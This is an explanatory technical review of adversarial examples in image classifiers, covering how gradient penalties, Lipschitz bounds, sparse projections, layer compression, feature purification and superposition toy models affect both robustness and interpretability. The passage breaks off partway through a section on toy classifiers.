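# Regularisation and architecture changes that reduce adversarial vulnerability, and their effect on interpretability

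## Adversarial examples, interpretability and the two kinds of intervention

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly to make a machine-learning model get it wrong, although its true label has not changed. The alteration is often too small for a person to see. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*) made GoogLeNet, an image classifier, misclassify an image by changing each pixel value by no more than the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record. The same altered input often causes errors in other models too, including those with a different design and different training data.

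Interpretability is the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs. Some researchers use its findings to make networks harder to fool with adversarial examples, either by adding a penalty to the training objective or by changing the architecture. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) lists results showing that networks trained to withstand attack tend to learn features that people can recognise, and that several techniques meant to make networks easier to read also make them harder to attack. Researchers still dispute whether improving one property reliably improves the other, partly because "interpretable" has more than one meaning.

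### Why many small changes add up

A linear classifier is enough to show adversarial vulnerability. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, uses colour images of 32 by 32 pixels. With three colour channels, each image consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. The classifier multiplies each number by a weight, adds the products and a constant, and labels the image "cat" if the total is positive and "dog" if it is negative. In this example, every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01.

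An attacker may now move each number by at most 8/255, or about 0.031. The best plan is to raise every number that has a positive weight and lower every number that has a negative one. Each move shifts the score by only 0.0003, but all 3,072 moves push the same way. Leaving aside numbers already close to 0 or 1, the total shift is the size of the move, ε, times the sum of the absolute weights:

ε × Σ|wᵢ| = (8/255) × 3,072 × 0.01 ≈ 0.96

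The attack moves a dog image's score from −0.5 to +0.46, so the classifier labels it a cat. Random noise of the same size, with the direction of each change decided by a coin toss, would typically shift the score by about 0.017, because most of the changes cancel out. Whether an image flips depends on the size of the shift relative to its clean score, so scaling down the classifier's weights and constant doesn't help. Halving them halves both the attacker's shift and the score of every clean image, and the same images still flip.

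Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are vulnerable for this reason, since designers build them from nearly linear parts to make them easy to train. But this can't be the full explanation. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the linearity assumption directly and found that an image and its adversarial version lie in different linear regions of the network, with more bends along the attack direction than along a random one. The arithmetic explains how tiny changes can accumulate, but not which patterns in a real network they act on.

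### Budgets, attacks and adversarial training

The limit of 8/255 in the example is a perturbation budget, the largest change an attacker may make. It is written ε and measured in a stated norm. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The ℓ2 norm is the overall length of the change, which is about 1.74 in the example. A claim of robustness means little unless it states both the norm and ε.

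For a deep network the attacker has no fixed list of weights to read off, and uses the input gradient instead, that is, the derivative of the model's loss with respect to each input number. The one-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues moves every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

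Here L is the loss, θ the model's parameters, y the true label and α the step size. The projection Π moves the image back inside the budget whenever a step takes it outside. The attacker usually starts from a random point within the budget and may restart several times. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better, and PGD became the standard test. The conjecture assumes that the gradients are informative, but some defences merely make them uninformative (gradient masking).

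Adversarial training turns the attack into a lesson. At each step the trainer attacks the current batch of inputs afresh, then updates the parameters to reduce the loss on the attacked versions. Mądry and colleagues wrote this as a problem with two nested parts:

min over θ of E[ max over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner problem is to find the change δ within the budget that increases the loss most, and the outer problem is to find parameters that keep that loss low. They also found that a network needs considerably more capacity to withstand strong attacks than to classify clean images.

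Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model classifies correctly, and robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) reports typical figures for CIFAR-10. An ordinary network had a clean accuracy of 94.1% and a robust accuracy of 0.7% under a 100-step PGD attack at 8/255. The adversarially trained version had 87.8% and 61.6%. Its robust accuracy was 83.2% at a budget of 3/255 but only 14.2% at 16/255, so the protection is real but weakens quickly at budgets above 8/255. Other defences need to be compared with this adversarially trained baseline.

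### Patterns that predict the label but break easily

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) gives the most influential account of what an attacker changes when a person can see no difference, which is the input's non-robust features. The paper defines a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean zero and unit variance. With labels y of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, so that E[y·f(x)] is at least some positive ρ. It is robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst allowed change δ to the input, so that E[min over δ of y·f(x + δ)] is still positive. A non-robust feature is useful but not robustly useful. Ordinary training rewards a network for predicting the label, whether it uses robust or non-robust features.

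The main experiment in "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" starts with a training image, say of a dog, and adds a small perturbation that makes an ordinary network classify it as a cat. The image is then labelled "cat", though to a person it still shows a dog. A new network trained only on such images reached 63.3% accuracy on normal, correctly labelled CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 95.3% for normal training and 10% for guessing. In a harsher version, each class always received the label of one particular other class, so a network that relied on the visible content would misclassify normal images. Accuracy was still 43.7%. The perturbations must therefore have contained information that also helps classify real images.

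*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) hypothesises that many of these patterns are small, predictive pieces of things people also recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers.

The evidence held up when Crawford and colleagues repeated the relabelling experiment, getting 62.0% and 33.4%. But they also found attacks that exploit no pattern in the data. They trained four more copies of the network from different random starting points, reasoning that a pattern in the data should affect all of them, unlike a flaw in one network. At a budget of 3/255, about 40% of the successful attacks on an ordinary network barely changed the copies' outputs. These attacks, which Crawford and colleagues call "adversarial bugs", made up only 0.2% at 8/255. Non-robust features thus seem to account for most attacks at the usual budget, while weaker attacks are a mixture of the two kinds.

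If the hypothesis is right and a network relies on patterns that people cannot see, an accurate explanation of its decisions will look like noise, and a readable one will omit some of what the network uses. Ilyas and colleagues concluded that explanations cannot be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model until training changes what the model uses.

### Looking inside a network

The oldest kind of explanation considered here is the saliency map, which is the input gradient drawn as an image. Bright areas mark the pixels the output is most sensitive to. For the linear classifier above, the map would show the weights, each either plus or minus 0.01. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, class such maps as attribution because they trace an output back to parts of the input without describing the computation in between.

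Mechanistic interpretability tries to describe the computations inside a network. Its practitioners also use the word "feature", but for a property of the input that the model represents internally, usually as a direction in its activations (the numbers a layer computes for a given input). In the simplest case, the direction coincides with one neuron, which is monosemantic, meaning that it responds to a single recognisable concept. Many neurons respond to more than one concept. For example, the same neuron may respond to both cats and cars.

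Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) proposed a reason in *Toy Models of Superposition*. A layer with n neurons can have at most n directions at right angles to one another, but a network may benefit from representing many more features than that. It can represent them with directions that overlap, which is called superposition. In one of the paper's small models, the directions for five features formed a pentagon in two dimensions. The overlap causes interference, so when one feature is active, others appear slightly active too. If most features are absent from most inputs, these false signals stay small and the network can filter them out.

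An attacker does not have to meet that condition. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, describe how a perturbation can change many overlapping features at once, each by a negligible amount, until their combined interference is too large for the filter to remove. The small changes add up as they do in the linear example, but across features instead of pixels. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, connects the two explanations by arguing that adversarial training makes a network drop non-robust features, which leaves fewer to represent and so reduces the need for overlap. It is less clear how far any of this holds outside small models. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) accepts the link between superposition and adversarial vulnerability in controlled examples, but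 regards its importance in general deep networks as unresolved.

Nobody has a list of the features in a real network, so researchers estimate them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of a few units from a large dictionary. One SAE for GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI, has 12,288 units for a layer of 768 dimensions and uses about 32 of them for each word or word fragment. Researchers hope that each unit corresponds to one feature.

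A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that carries out a particular behaviour. In a vision model, for example, a circuit for "crocodile" might join filters for scales, sharp teeth and long snouts (*Certified Circuits*, 2026). To check a proposed circuit, researchers disable everything outside it and measure the share of the full model's behaviour that remains, called the circuit's faithfulness.

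### Penalties and architecture changes

A penalty adds a term to the quantity that training minimises:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × penalty

Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, penalised large input gradients. The coefficient λ sets how much accuracy the trainer will risk to make those gradients smaller. The idea for the penalty came from an observation about explanations, set out in *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* (2018), that people who work on computer vision seldom look at raw input gradients because they are so noisy, even though many attacks use exactly those gradients. A network with smoother gradients might then be both easier to interpret and harder to attack.

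An architecture change alters the parts of the network or the way they connect. It too can start from something seen inside a model. If neurons respond to unrelated concepts because features overlap, a designer can try a layer that discourages overlap. Bereska and Gavves describe one attempt, a different activation function (the rule that turns a neuron's input into its output), which produced more monosemantic neurons but made some of the others harder to interpret. Shi and colleagues report another, in which researchers split neurons into sparser ones while keeping the number of non-zero connections fixed. Accuracy improved, but splitting the neurons at random worked nearly as well. An intervention may therefore help for reasons that have little to do with the finding that inspired it.

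*Mechanistic Interpretability for Adversarial Robustness* (Bereska, 2024), a research proposal, sets out the general procedure of finding the brittle features or circuits, designing a penalty or an architectural change aimed at them, and testing whether robustness improves without loss of interpretability. A penalty acts only during training and afterwards affects the model only through the trained weights. An architectural change is still present whenever the model runs, so attackers have to work through it, and testers have to make sure that the attacks they use can do so. Adversarial training changes the training inputs instead, and researchers can combine it with both kinds of intervention.

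### Three meanings of "interpretable"

Some studies call a network interpretable when its input gradients are readable, meaning that a saliency map shows the outline of the object rather than speckle. This property is the easiest to show to people, but it concerns only the network's sensitivity to its input. Two networks with equally clear maps may compute their answers quite differently.

Others look for separable features, usually by testing whether an SAE of fixed size reconstructs the activations more accurately, or whether fewer of its units are active during a task. Both measures are indirect. Shi and colleagues cite work in which SAEs whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations. Different measures can also give conflicting results. Gorton and Lewis found lower reconstruction error in more robust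 image networks and took it as a sign of less superposition. Bereska and colleagues counted effective features instead, and found that adversarial training can increase their number when the task is simple and the network has spare capacity.

In its most demanding sense, interpretability means having a small faithful circuit, one with few connections to inspect that still accounts for most of the model's behaviour. Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, tested whether models with more separable features also have smaller circuits. He trained two copies of GPT-2 Small further on the same text, one of them adversarially. Both remained more than 99% accurate at choosing the right name to complete a sentence. The robust version had more separable features, with 1,196 SAE units active on the task against 1,612 in the standard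 version. On the grid of circuit sizes he tried, both versions needed 1,000 connections to reach 85% faithfulness, but to reach 95% the robust version needed 2,000 and the standard version 16,000.

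## What theory predicts about gradient penalties, sparsity and compression

For the linear classifier in the previous section, an attacker can shift the score by at most ε times the sum of the absolute weights. A deep network has no single list of weights to add up, but its loss is approximately linear close to any one input, with the input gradient in place of the weights. The case for gradient penalties relies on that approximation. Theories about sparse and compressed networks instead start from the weight matrices and how much each layer can amplify a small change to its input.

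### Deriving the gradient penalty

Write L(x) for the loss on an input x with its correct label, and g for the input gradient ∇ₓL(x). If an attacker adds a small change δ, a first-order Taylor expansion gives

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g · δ

The attacker wants g · δ to be as large as the budget allows. Under an ℓ∞ budget every input number can move by up to ε independently of the others, so the best plan is to move each one by ε in the direction of its gradient's sign. All the products are then positive and add up to ε(|g₁| + |g₂| + …), which is ε times the ℓ1 norm of the gradient. An ℓ2 budget limits only the overall length of δ. The best plan is then to point δ straight along the gradient, and the increase is ε times the gradient's ℓ2 norm. Both are cases of one rule:

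max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of g · δ = ε‖g‖*

The star marks the dual norm of whichever norm limits the attack. The dual of ℓ∞ is ℓ1, and ℓ2 is its own dual.

In the linear example, the score has 3,072 gradient entries of size 0.01, so the gradient's ℓ1 norm is 30.72 and its ℓ2 norm is about 0.554. An ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of 8/255 and an ℓ2 attacker with a budget of 1.74 can each shift the score by 0.96, because they choose the same change when the entries are equal in size. If a gradient with the same ℓ2 norm were concentrated in a few pixels, the ℓ2 attacker could shift the score just as far, but the ℓ∞ attacker could shift it much less, because it cannot change any pixel by more than 8/255.

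Adding the predicted increase to the ordinary loss gives an objective that a trainer can minimise:

total loss = L(x) + ε‖∇ₓL(x)‖*

*A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples* (2015) derives the penalty in this general form. In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) showed that if half the training loss comes from clean inputs and half from attacked ones, the objective equals, to first order, the ordinary loss plus ε/2 times the dual norm. For small budgets, a gradient penalty and adversarial training are therefore nearly equivalent. A theorem in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) also treats ℓ∞ adversarial training as an average ℓ1 penalty on input gradients.

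Ross and Doshi-Velez penalised the square of the ℓ2 norm, which the derivation above does not produce. Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness*, obtained the squared form by replacing the hard budget with a cost that grows with the square of the attack's size. If that cost is ‖δ‖²/2s, the attacked loss is at most

L(x) + (λ/2)‖∇ₓL(x)‖*², with λ = s/(1 − sC)

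Here C is the maximum curvature of the loss, or the fastest its gradient can change, and a larger s means a smaller penalty on large attacks. The result holds only when s is below 1/C, so for a sharply curved loss it covers only very small attacks.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also used the dual norm to predict how vulnerability depends on image size. A neuron with d inputs usually starts with random weights of typical size 1/√d, which keeps the scale of signals steady across layers. The absolute weights then add up to roughly d × 1/√d = √d. They prove that the ℓ1 norm of the input gradient also grows as √d for most standard feedforward networks at the start of training, almost regardless of how the layers connect. Going from images of 32 by 32 pixels to 224 by 224 multiplies the number of inputs by 49 and the gradient norm by about 7. In experiments, this growth persisted after both ordinary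 and adversarial training and faded only under strong regularisation. Rearranging standard layers should therefore do little by itself, and they suggest that a lasting remedy may need new kinds of network module.

### Where the approximation fails

The first-order expansion leaves out everything that happens to the gradient between x and x + δ. Finlay and Oberman put the missing part back as an error term:

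L(x + δ) ≤ L(x) + ε‖∇ₓL(x)‖* + ω(ε)

ω(ε) is the largest error the linear approximation can make within the budget. A small gradient guarantees nothing if ω(ε) is large. Networks built from ReLUs, units that output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged, consist of linear pieces joined at bends. The piece that contains an image may be almost flat while its neighbour is steep. PGD then gets no useful direction from the gradient and may miss an adversarial example close by, which is a form of gradient masking.

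Adversarial training seems to reduce the curvature of the loss as well as its slope. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, found a large drop in curvature around the inputs after adversarial training. They used a quadratic approximation to argue that low curvature and robustness go together, and proposed penalising curvature directly.

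Errors also grow with the budget. For a smooth loss, ω(ε) is proportional to ε², so doubling the budget doubles the linear term and quadruples the error. The regulariser in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026), which also relies on a linear approximation of the network, gives a rough idea of the usable range. It matched 40-step PGD training up to an ℓ2 budget of 0.012 relative to the size of the input, and three-step PGD training up to 0.02, but fell behind beyond those budgets. For comparison, changing every value of a mid-grey image by 8/255 is a relative ℓ2 change of about 0.06.

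A third failure comes from the scale of the scores, not from approximation. As with the linear classifier, scaling down all of a network's scores shrinks its gradients without moving the decision boundary. Robustness depends on the gap between the current score and a wrong answer, divided by the slope. Finlay and Oberman use this to explain why defensive distillation, an early defence, failed. It raises the "temperature" of the softmax, the final step that turns scores into probabilities. At a high temperature, all N classes get a probability close to 1/N, so both the gradients and the gap shrink. At a temperature near zero, the probabilities jump between 0 and 1, and the steepest slope grows without limit.

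The penalty also acts only at the training images. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that gradient norms differed strikingly between training and test images, and suggested that away from the training data a network's gradients may return towards their large initial values.

### Lipschitz bounds

A stronger guarantee has to limit the slope everywhere. A function f has Lipschitz constant K if, for every pair of inputs,

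‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ K‖x − x′‖

Suppose the correct class leads its nearest rival by a margin m, and the difference between their scores has Lipschitz constant K. Then no change to the input smaller than m/K can alter the predicted class. This guarantee involves no approximation and holds against any attack.

Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues (2025) note in *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* that computing K exactly is NP-hard even for the simplest neural networks, so researchers use an upper bound instead. The usual bound is the product of the layers' operator norms. A layer's operator norm is the most its weight matrix can stretch any input. It equals the matrix's largest singular value if length is measured in ℓ2, and the largest sum of absolute weights in any row (one neuron's incoming weights) if length is measured in ℓ∞. Ten layers that each stretch inputs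 by at most 2 give a bound of 1,024, but the true constant may be far lower because the directions that successive layers stretch most rarely line up. Even the true constant describes only the steepest point in the whole input space, which may be far from any real image.

For these reasons, a useful guarantee usually requires control over every layer. If no layer can increase the distance between two inputs, neither can the network. *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) adds that under the same condition, with ℓ2 distances, a bound on the network's curvature is a sum over its layers. A gradient penalty can lower slopes at the training images, but a guarantee has to cover images the network has never processed, so it can only come from the weights. A Lipschitz guarantee therefore becomes a constraint on the architecture. The drawback is that the constrained layers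 also cannot amplify small but real differences between classes.

### Sparse projections

Sparsity seems a natural way to lower these norms, and it also appeals to people who want interpretable networks, because a unit with few inputs is easier to describe. Steunou, Druilhe and Saue (2025) tested sparsity at the input of a classifier in *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers*. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which the training images vary most and replaces each image with its coordinates along them. An ordinary component usually gives weight to nearly every pixel. Sparse PCA limits the total absolute weight, which sets most weights to zero. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each, Steunou and colleagues kept about 5% of the weights in each component.

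If a linear classifier with weights u sits on top of the projection matrix W, the combined weight on each pixel is an entry of Wᵀu. The prediction cannot change under an ℓ∞ attack of size ε as long as

m(x) > ε‖Wᵀu‖₁

where m(x) is the margin by which the score falls on the correct side. For an ℓ2 attack the ℓ2 norm takes the place of the ℓ1 norm. With more than two classes, the same test applies to the correct class paired with each rival. This is the linear calculation from the previous section turned into a certificate, and for a linear classifier it is exact.

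Sparsity might help by limiting how much an ℓ∞ attacker can change a component's output. If a component's weights have a Euclidean length of 1 and are spread evenly over 784 pixels, their absolute values add up to √784 = 28. If they are spread over only 39 pixels, the sum is at most √39, or about 6.2, so the same attacker can change the output much less. The gain is less certain once a classifier combines 100 or more components, because together they may use every pixel.

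Steunou and colleagues argue that zeroing weights also lowers the ℓ2 operator norm, but their definitions do not support this. They define ordinary PCA components as orthogonal and of length 1, so the matrix of components has an operator norm of exactly 1. Their sparse components also have length 1 but need not be orthogonal, so the operator norm of their matrix is at least 1.

The experiments also fit the ℓ∞ argument better. With a small non-linear network on top and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, the one-step attack cut accuracy on MNIST to below 80% with ordinary PCA, while accuracy with sparse PCA stayed above 95%. At a budget of 0.2, accuracy was near chance with ordinary PCA and around 70% with sparse PCA. Under ℓ2 attacks on MNIST, the two versions performed similarly at small budgets, and sparse PCA did better at larger ones. On a second task, telling aeroplanes from frogs, sparse PCA had a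 clearer lead under ℓ2 attacks but only a slight one under Square Attack, which makes random changes and uses only the model's output probabilities. Steunou and colleagues did not compare either version with adversarial training. The exact certificates also do not cover these networks. For a non-linear classifier, the bound is the operator norm of W times the classifier's own Lipschitz constant, and nothing in the training kept that constant small.

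### Compressed layers

Barsbey and colleagues reach a seemingly opposite conclusion, that compressible networks are easier to attack. They study networks that can be compressed by removing whole parts. A layer has neuron compressibility if a few rows of its weight matrix account for most of the matrix's total magnitude, so the other neurons can be removed with little effect. It has spectral compressibility if a few singular values are much larger than the rest, so a low-rank matrix can approximate the weight matrix.

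Take a matrix of 100 by 100 weights whose squares add up to 100, which gives it a Frobenius norm (the square root of that total) of 10. If its 100 singular values are equal, each is 1 and the layer stretches nothing. If one of them holds almost all the weight, it is close to 10, and a perturbation pointing in its direction comes out ten times as long. The general bound for a layer of width h is

‖W‖₂ ≤ (1 − ε_σ)/(1 − β_σ) × (√h / k_σ) × ‖W‖_F

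Here k_σ is the number of dominant singular values, ε_σ the share of the total that lies outside them, β_σ a measure from 0 to 1 of how unequal they are, and ‖W‖_F the Frobenius norm. The upper bound rises as k_σ falls. This alone doesn't prove that the norm itself rises, but the paper also derives a lower bound that increases in the same way when few singular values dominate.

The bound for neurons explains how these results fit with those on sparse PCA:

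‖W‖∞ ≤ (1 − ε_ν)/(1 − β_ν) × (√(h·k_r) + h·ε_r)/k_ν × ‖W‖_F

The bound has the number of dominant rows, k_ν, in its denominator and the number of dominant weights within each row, k_r, in its numerator. It therefore rises when a layer's weight is concentrated in fewer neurons and falls when each neuron has fewer inputs. Sparse PCA reduces the inputs to each neuron, and no row can dominate because all its rows have the same length. Barsbey and colleagues tested the distinction by adding a penalty on individual weights. The penalty offset the damage from neuron compressibility under ℓ∞ attacks but did not help with spectral compressibility, whose bound has no k_r term.

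They tested the main prediction on a network with one hidden layer, using a penalty to concentrate the singular values while holding the Frobenius norm constant. Robust accuracy fell steeply as the penalty grew, and the attacks lined up with the dominant directions. In one example, PGD settled on the strongest direction by its sixth step. An attack without access to gradients also reached it after about 200 steps, so exploiting the weakness doesn't require gradient access.

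A larger test used Swin Transformer, a pretrained image model, trained further on photographs of house numbers with increasingly strong penalties that favoured a few dominant neurons. Clean accuracy fell only from 88.9% to 87.5%, but robust accuracy against perturbations of size 2/255 fell from 38.4% to 8.3%. The weakest penalties reduced robust accuracy by no more than three percentage points, so mild compression may be fairly safe.

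The pattern also appeared when compressibility came from building layers out of low-rank factors or from a high learning rate. Adversarial training raised robust accuracy overall but did not remove the relative decline. Compressibility also made networks vulnerable to universal perturbations, which are single changes that work on many different images. Scaling up all the weights lowered ordinary robustness but did not create this vulnerability. The kind of simplification therefore matters to anyone who simplifies a network to understand it. Leaving fewer important neurons to inspect may create directions an attacker can exploit, but the ℓ∞ bound does not imply the same risk for leaving fewer inputs per neuron.

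### Feature purification

Norms describe how far a layer can stretch an attack, but not why ordinary training produces weights that respond to one. Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Feature Purification*, give an answer for a model simple enough to analyse completely. Each input is a sum of about k patterns out of d possible ones, plus noise:

x = Mz + ξ

The columns of M are the patterns, which lie at right angles to one another. The vector z, mostly zeros, records which of them are present and how strongly. The label is the sign of a weighted sum of z, with weights w*. A network with one hidden layer of ReLUs learns to predict it. After ordinary training, the weights of a typical successful neuron look like this, leaving out constants and minor factors:

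wᵢ ≈ Mⱼ + (k/d) × Σ w*ⱼ′Mⱼ′, summed over every other pattern j′

The neuron has learned one pattern, Mⱼ, and a faint trace of all the others. Allen-Zhu and Li call this trace a dense mixture. A clean input contains few patterns, so it changes the mixture's response by only about k/d times the input's length. An attacker can add a little of every pattern, which changes the response by about k/√d times the perturbation's length. With d = 10,000, the mixture responds roughly 100 times as strongly to the perturbation as to a clean input of the same length.

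Gradient descent creates the mixture because each step moves the weights in a direction that correlates with the label on average. The sum of all the patterns, weighted by w*, always correlates with the label to some degree, even when it would be a poor classifier by itself. Clean inputs hardly activate the mixture, so clean training never removes it. Allen-Zhu and Li prove that the resulting network has almost perfect clean accuracy and almost no robust accuracy, even with unlimited training data. Adversarial training then makes robust accuracy almost perfect against any ℓ2 attack within the budget, though the weights as a whole change very little relative to their size. The patterns are orthogonal, so the mixture cannot come from superposition.

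The repair depends on the ReLUs. Because they can cancel weak signals, a network of this kind can withstand ℓ2 changes approaching 1/√k, while a linear classifier fails at around 1/√d. For k = 27 and d = 10,000, again ignoring constants, those sizes are 0.19 and 0.01. This agrees with the finding of Mądry and colleagues that robust networks need more capacity.

On this account, adversarial training cleans up the features a network already has, rather than discarding them or learning new ones. In Elimadi's explanation, by contrast, the network drops its non-robust features. Allen-Zhu and Li looked for purification in AlexNet and ResNet-34, two image classifiers, on CIFAR-10. Most neurons pointed in nearly the same direction before and after adversarial training, and that direction was very different from their random starting weights. For ResNet-34, however, they stopped the adversarial stage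 as soon as accuracy reached a target, because individual neurons can change much more if training continues. Part of the similarity may come from that choice.

Purification would also explain why robust networks look more readable. To picture what a neuron responds to, a researcher can start from a random image and repeatedly adjust it to excite the neuron more. In deep layers of ordinary networks, this simple method produces images close to noise, but Allen-Zhu and Li obtained recognisable images from robust networks. They attribute the noise to dense mixtures, which don't correspond to anything a person would recognise.

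### Assumptions behind the theorems

Feature purification depends on both the data and the training method. Allen-Zhu and Li point out that on some simpler data, such as certain mixtures of Gaussians with linear labels, ordinary gradient descent finds the most robust classifier. Their proof of feature purification covers networks with one hidden layer, and natural images have far more structure than a sparse sum of patterns. The proof therefore doesn't establish how much of a deep network's vulnerability comes from dense mixtures.

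Barsbey and colleagues prove their bounds for fully connected ReLU networks, so the results on transformers support the theory experimentally but are not covered by the theorem. In a small network on MNIST, the bound correlated closely (0.947) with the measured rise in loss under attack but was about ten times too high, so it may be good enough to rank similar models but not to certify one. The comparison of compressed and uncompressed layers also assumes equal total weight, whereas real compression methods often shrink the weights too, which helps robustness. With a standard penalty that both compresses layers and shrinks weights, robust accuracy rose slightly and then fell as the penalty grew stronger. For all but the simplest networks, Finlay and Oberman had to estimate the steepest slope and the error term in their bounds from samples, so those bounds are estimates rather than guarantees.

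Every perturbation budget in this section is a distance between lists of continuous numbers, but someone attacking a language model usually swaps or adds whole words. A first-order expansion around the original text is a poor guide to the effect of such discrete changes.

None of the theorems measures interpretability either. Allen-Zhu and Li can separate a pure feature from a dense mixture because they chose the patterns in M. Researchers who want the same certainty have to specify the features in advance, which requires building small models.

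## Experiments on small models where feature overlap can be controlled

The toy models in this research are networks with one narrow layer, trained on synthetic inputs. Each input number represents one feature, so researchers know every feature in advance and can read its direction from the trained weights. This lets them measure the overlap between features exactly, change it, and check whether adversarial vulnerability also changes.

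### How one feature disturbs the reading of another

Suppose a layer represents feature i by a direction vᵢ of length 1, and let aᵢ be the feature's activation, or how strongly it is present. The layer's activations are the sum h = Σ aᵢvᵢ. To read feature j, the next layer takes the dot product of h with vⱼ:

reading of j = vⱼ · h = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vⱼ · vᵢ), summed over every i other than j

The first term is the feature's own activation. The sum is the interference from all other features, each of which contributes its activation times the overlap between its direction and vⱼ. Directions at right angles have zero overlap.

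Three features in a plane, with directions 120° apart, show what an attacker can do with this. Each pair has an overlap of cos 120° = −0.5. If the attacker lowers features 2 and 3 by 0.1 each and leaves feature 1 alone, the reading of feature 1 changes by

(−0.1)(−0.5) + (−0.1)(−0.5) = +0.1

The three directions add up to zero, so lowering features 2 and 3 moves h to the same point as raising feature 1 by 0.1. Every later layer therefore produces the same output in both cases.

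An attacker with an ℓ2 budget can shift the reading of feature 1 the most by changing all three features in the proportions 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The shift is then √1.5, or about 1.22, times the budget. If the directions were at right angles, the largest possible shift would equal the budget. For n directions spread evenly over m dimensions, the factor is √(n/m), which is about 2.2 for 100 features in 20 dimensions. These figures apply before any ReLU is applied. A ReLU with a negative bias removes small false readings, so an attack has to push the interference past the threshold set by the bias.

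### Vulnerability rises with overlap

Elhage and colleagues trained small models to compress feature values into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct them, with a ReLU on each output. The experimenter controls overlap through sparsity, the probability that a feature is zero on a given input. When features often occur together, interference raises the loss more than representing an extra feature lowers it, so the network represents only as many features as it has dimensions. As features become rarer, it represents more features than dimensions. With five features, two dimensions and no sparsity, the network represented two features at right angles. At 80% sparsity it represented four, as two "antipodal" pairs pointing in opposite directions, and at 90% it represented all five in the pentagon described earlier.

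To measure superposition, Elhage and colleagues used the number of features per dimension:

features per dimension = ‖W‖²_F / m

Each column of the weight matrix W is the direction of one feature. A column's length is close to 1 if the model represents the feature and close to 0 if it doesn't, so the squared Frobenius norm of W is roughly the number of represented features.

Elhage and colleagues then attacked the models with an ℓ2 budget of a tenth of the average input length. Gradient attacks worked poorly on very sparse data because the output ReLUs were at zero 99% of the time and passed back no gradient, which is gradient masking even though nobody had tried to defend the model. The researchers therefore calculated the best perturbation for each feature directly from the weights and kept the most harmful one. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed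 the number of features per dimension. More data might not help, since overlapping directions can remain the best solution even with unlimited sparse data. Elhage and colleagues were reluctant to say how much of this carries over to practical networks, because other good explanations of adversarial examples do not involve superposition.

Gorton and Lewis extended the experiment with 100 equally important features in 20 dimensions. They trained 30 models, varying the probability that a feature is present from 1.0 down to 0.1. They returned to a gradient attack for their main results, since the best attack on a single output need not cause the largest total error. They added a little noise to the input to avoid gradient masking, then took one gradient step within the same limit on perturbation size. Vulnerability again rose with the number of features per dimension. When they repeated the calculated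 attacks of Elhage and colleagues, the correlation between the two was about 0.99.

Vulnerability to the gradient attack dipped sharply where the features formed antipodal pairs. Gorton and Lewis have no explanation for the dip, but they conjecture that the pattern of interference matters as well as its total amount.

Changing the sparsity also changes the test data. Gorton and Lewis argue that this should work against their result, because sparser inputs activate fewer ReLUs, which leaves an attack fewer routes to the output.

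The formula for features per dimension in their paper divides by the number of features, 100, instead of the number of dimensions, 20. This is probably a misprint, because they treat any value above 1 as a sign of superposition, and dividing by 100 would give about 1 even for a model that represented every feature. Dividing by 20 would give about 5. All the models have 100 features and 20 dimensions, so the wrong divisor would change the scale of the measurements but not their correlation with vulnerability.

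### Predicting an attack from the class directions

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, built a toy classifier because a model that only reconstructs its input cannot misclassify anything. Each class has its own group of input values that serve as evidence for it, and the correct label is the class whose values have the largest total. This simple rule let them recalculate the correct label after every perturbation and count an attack as successful only if it changed the prediction but not the correct label. Nobody can automate this check for photographs.

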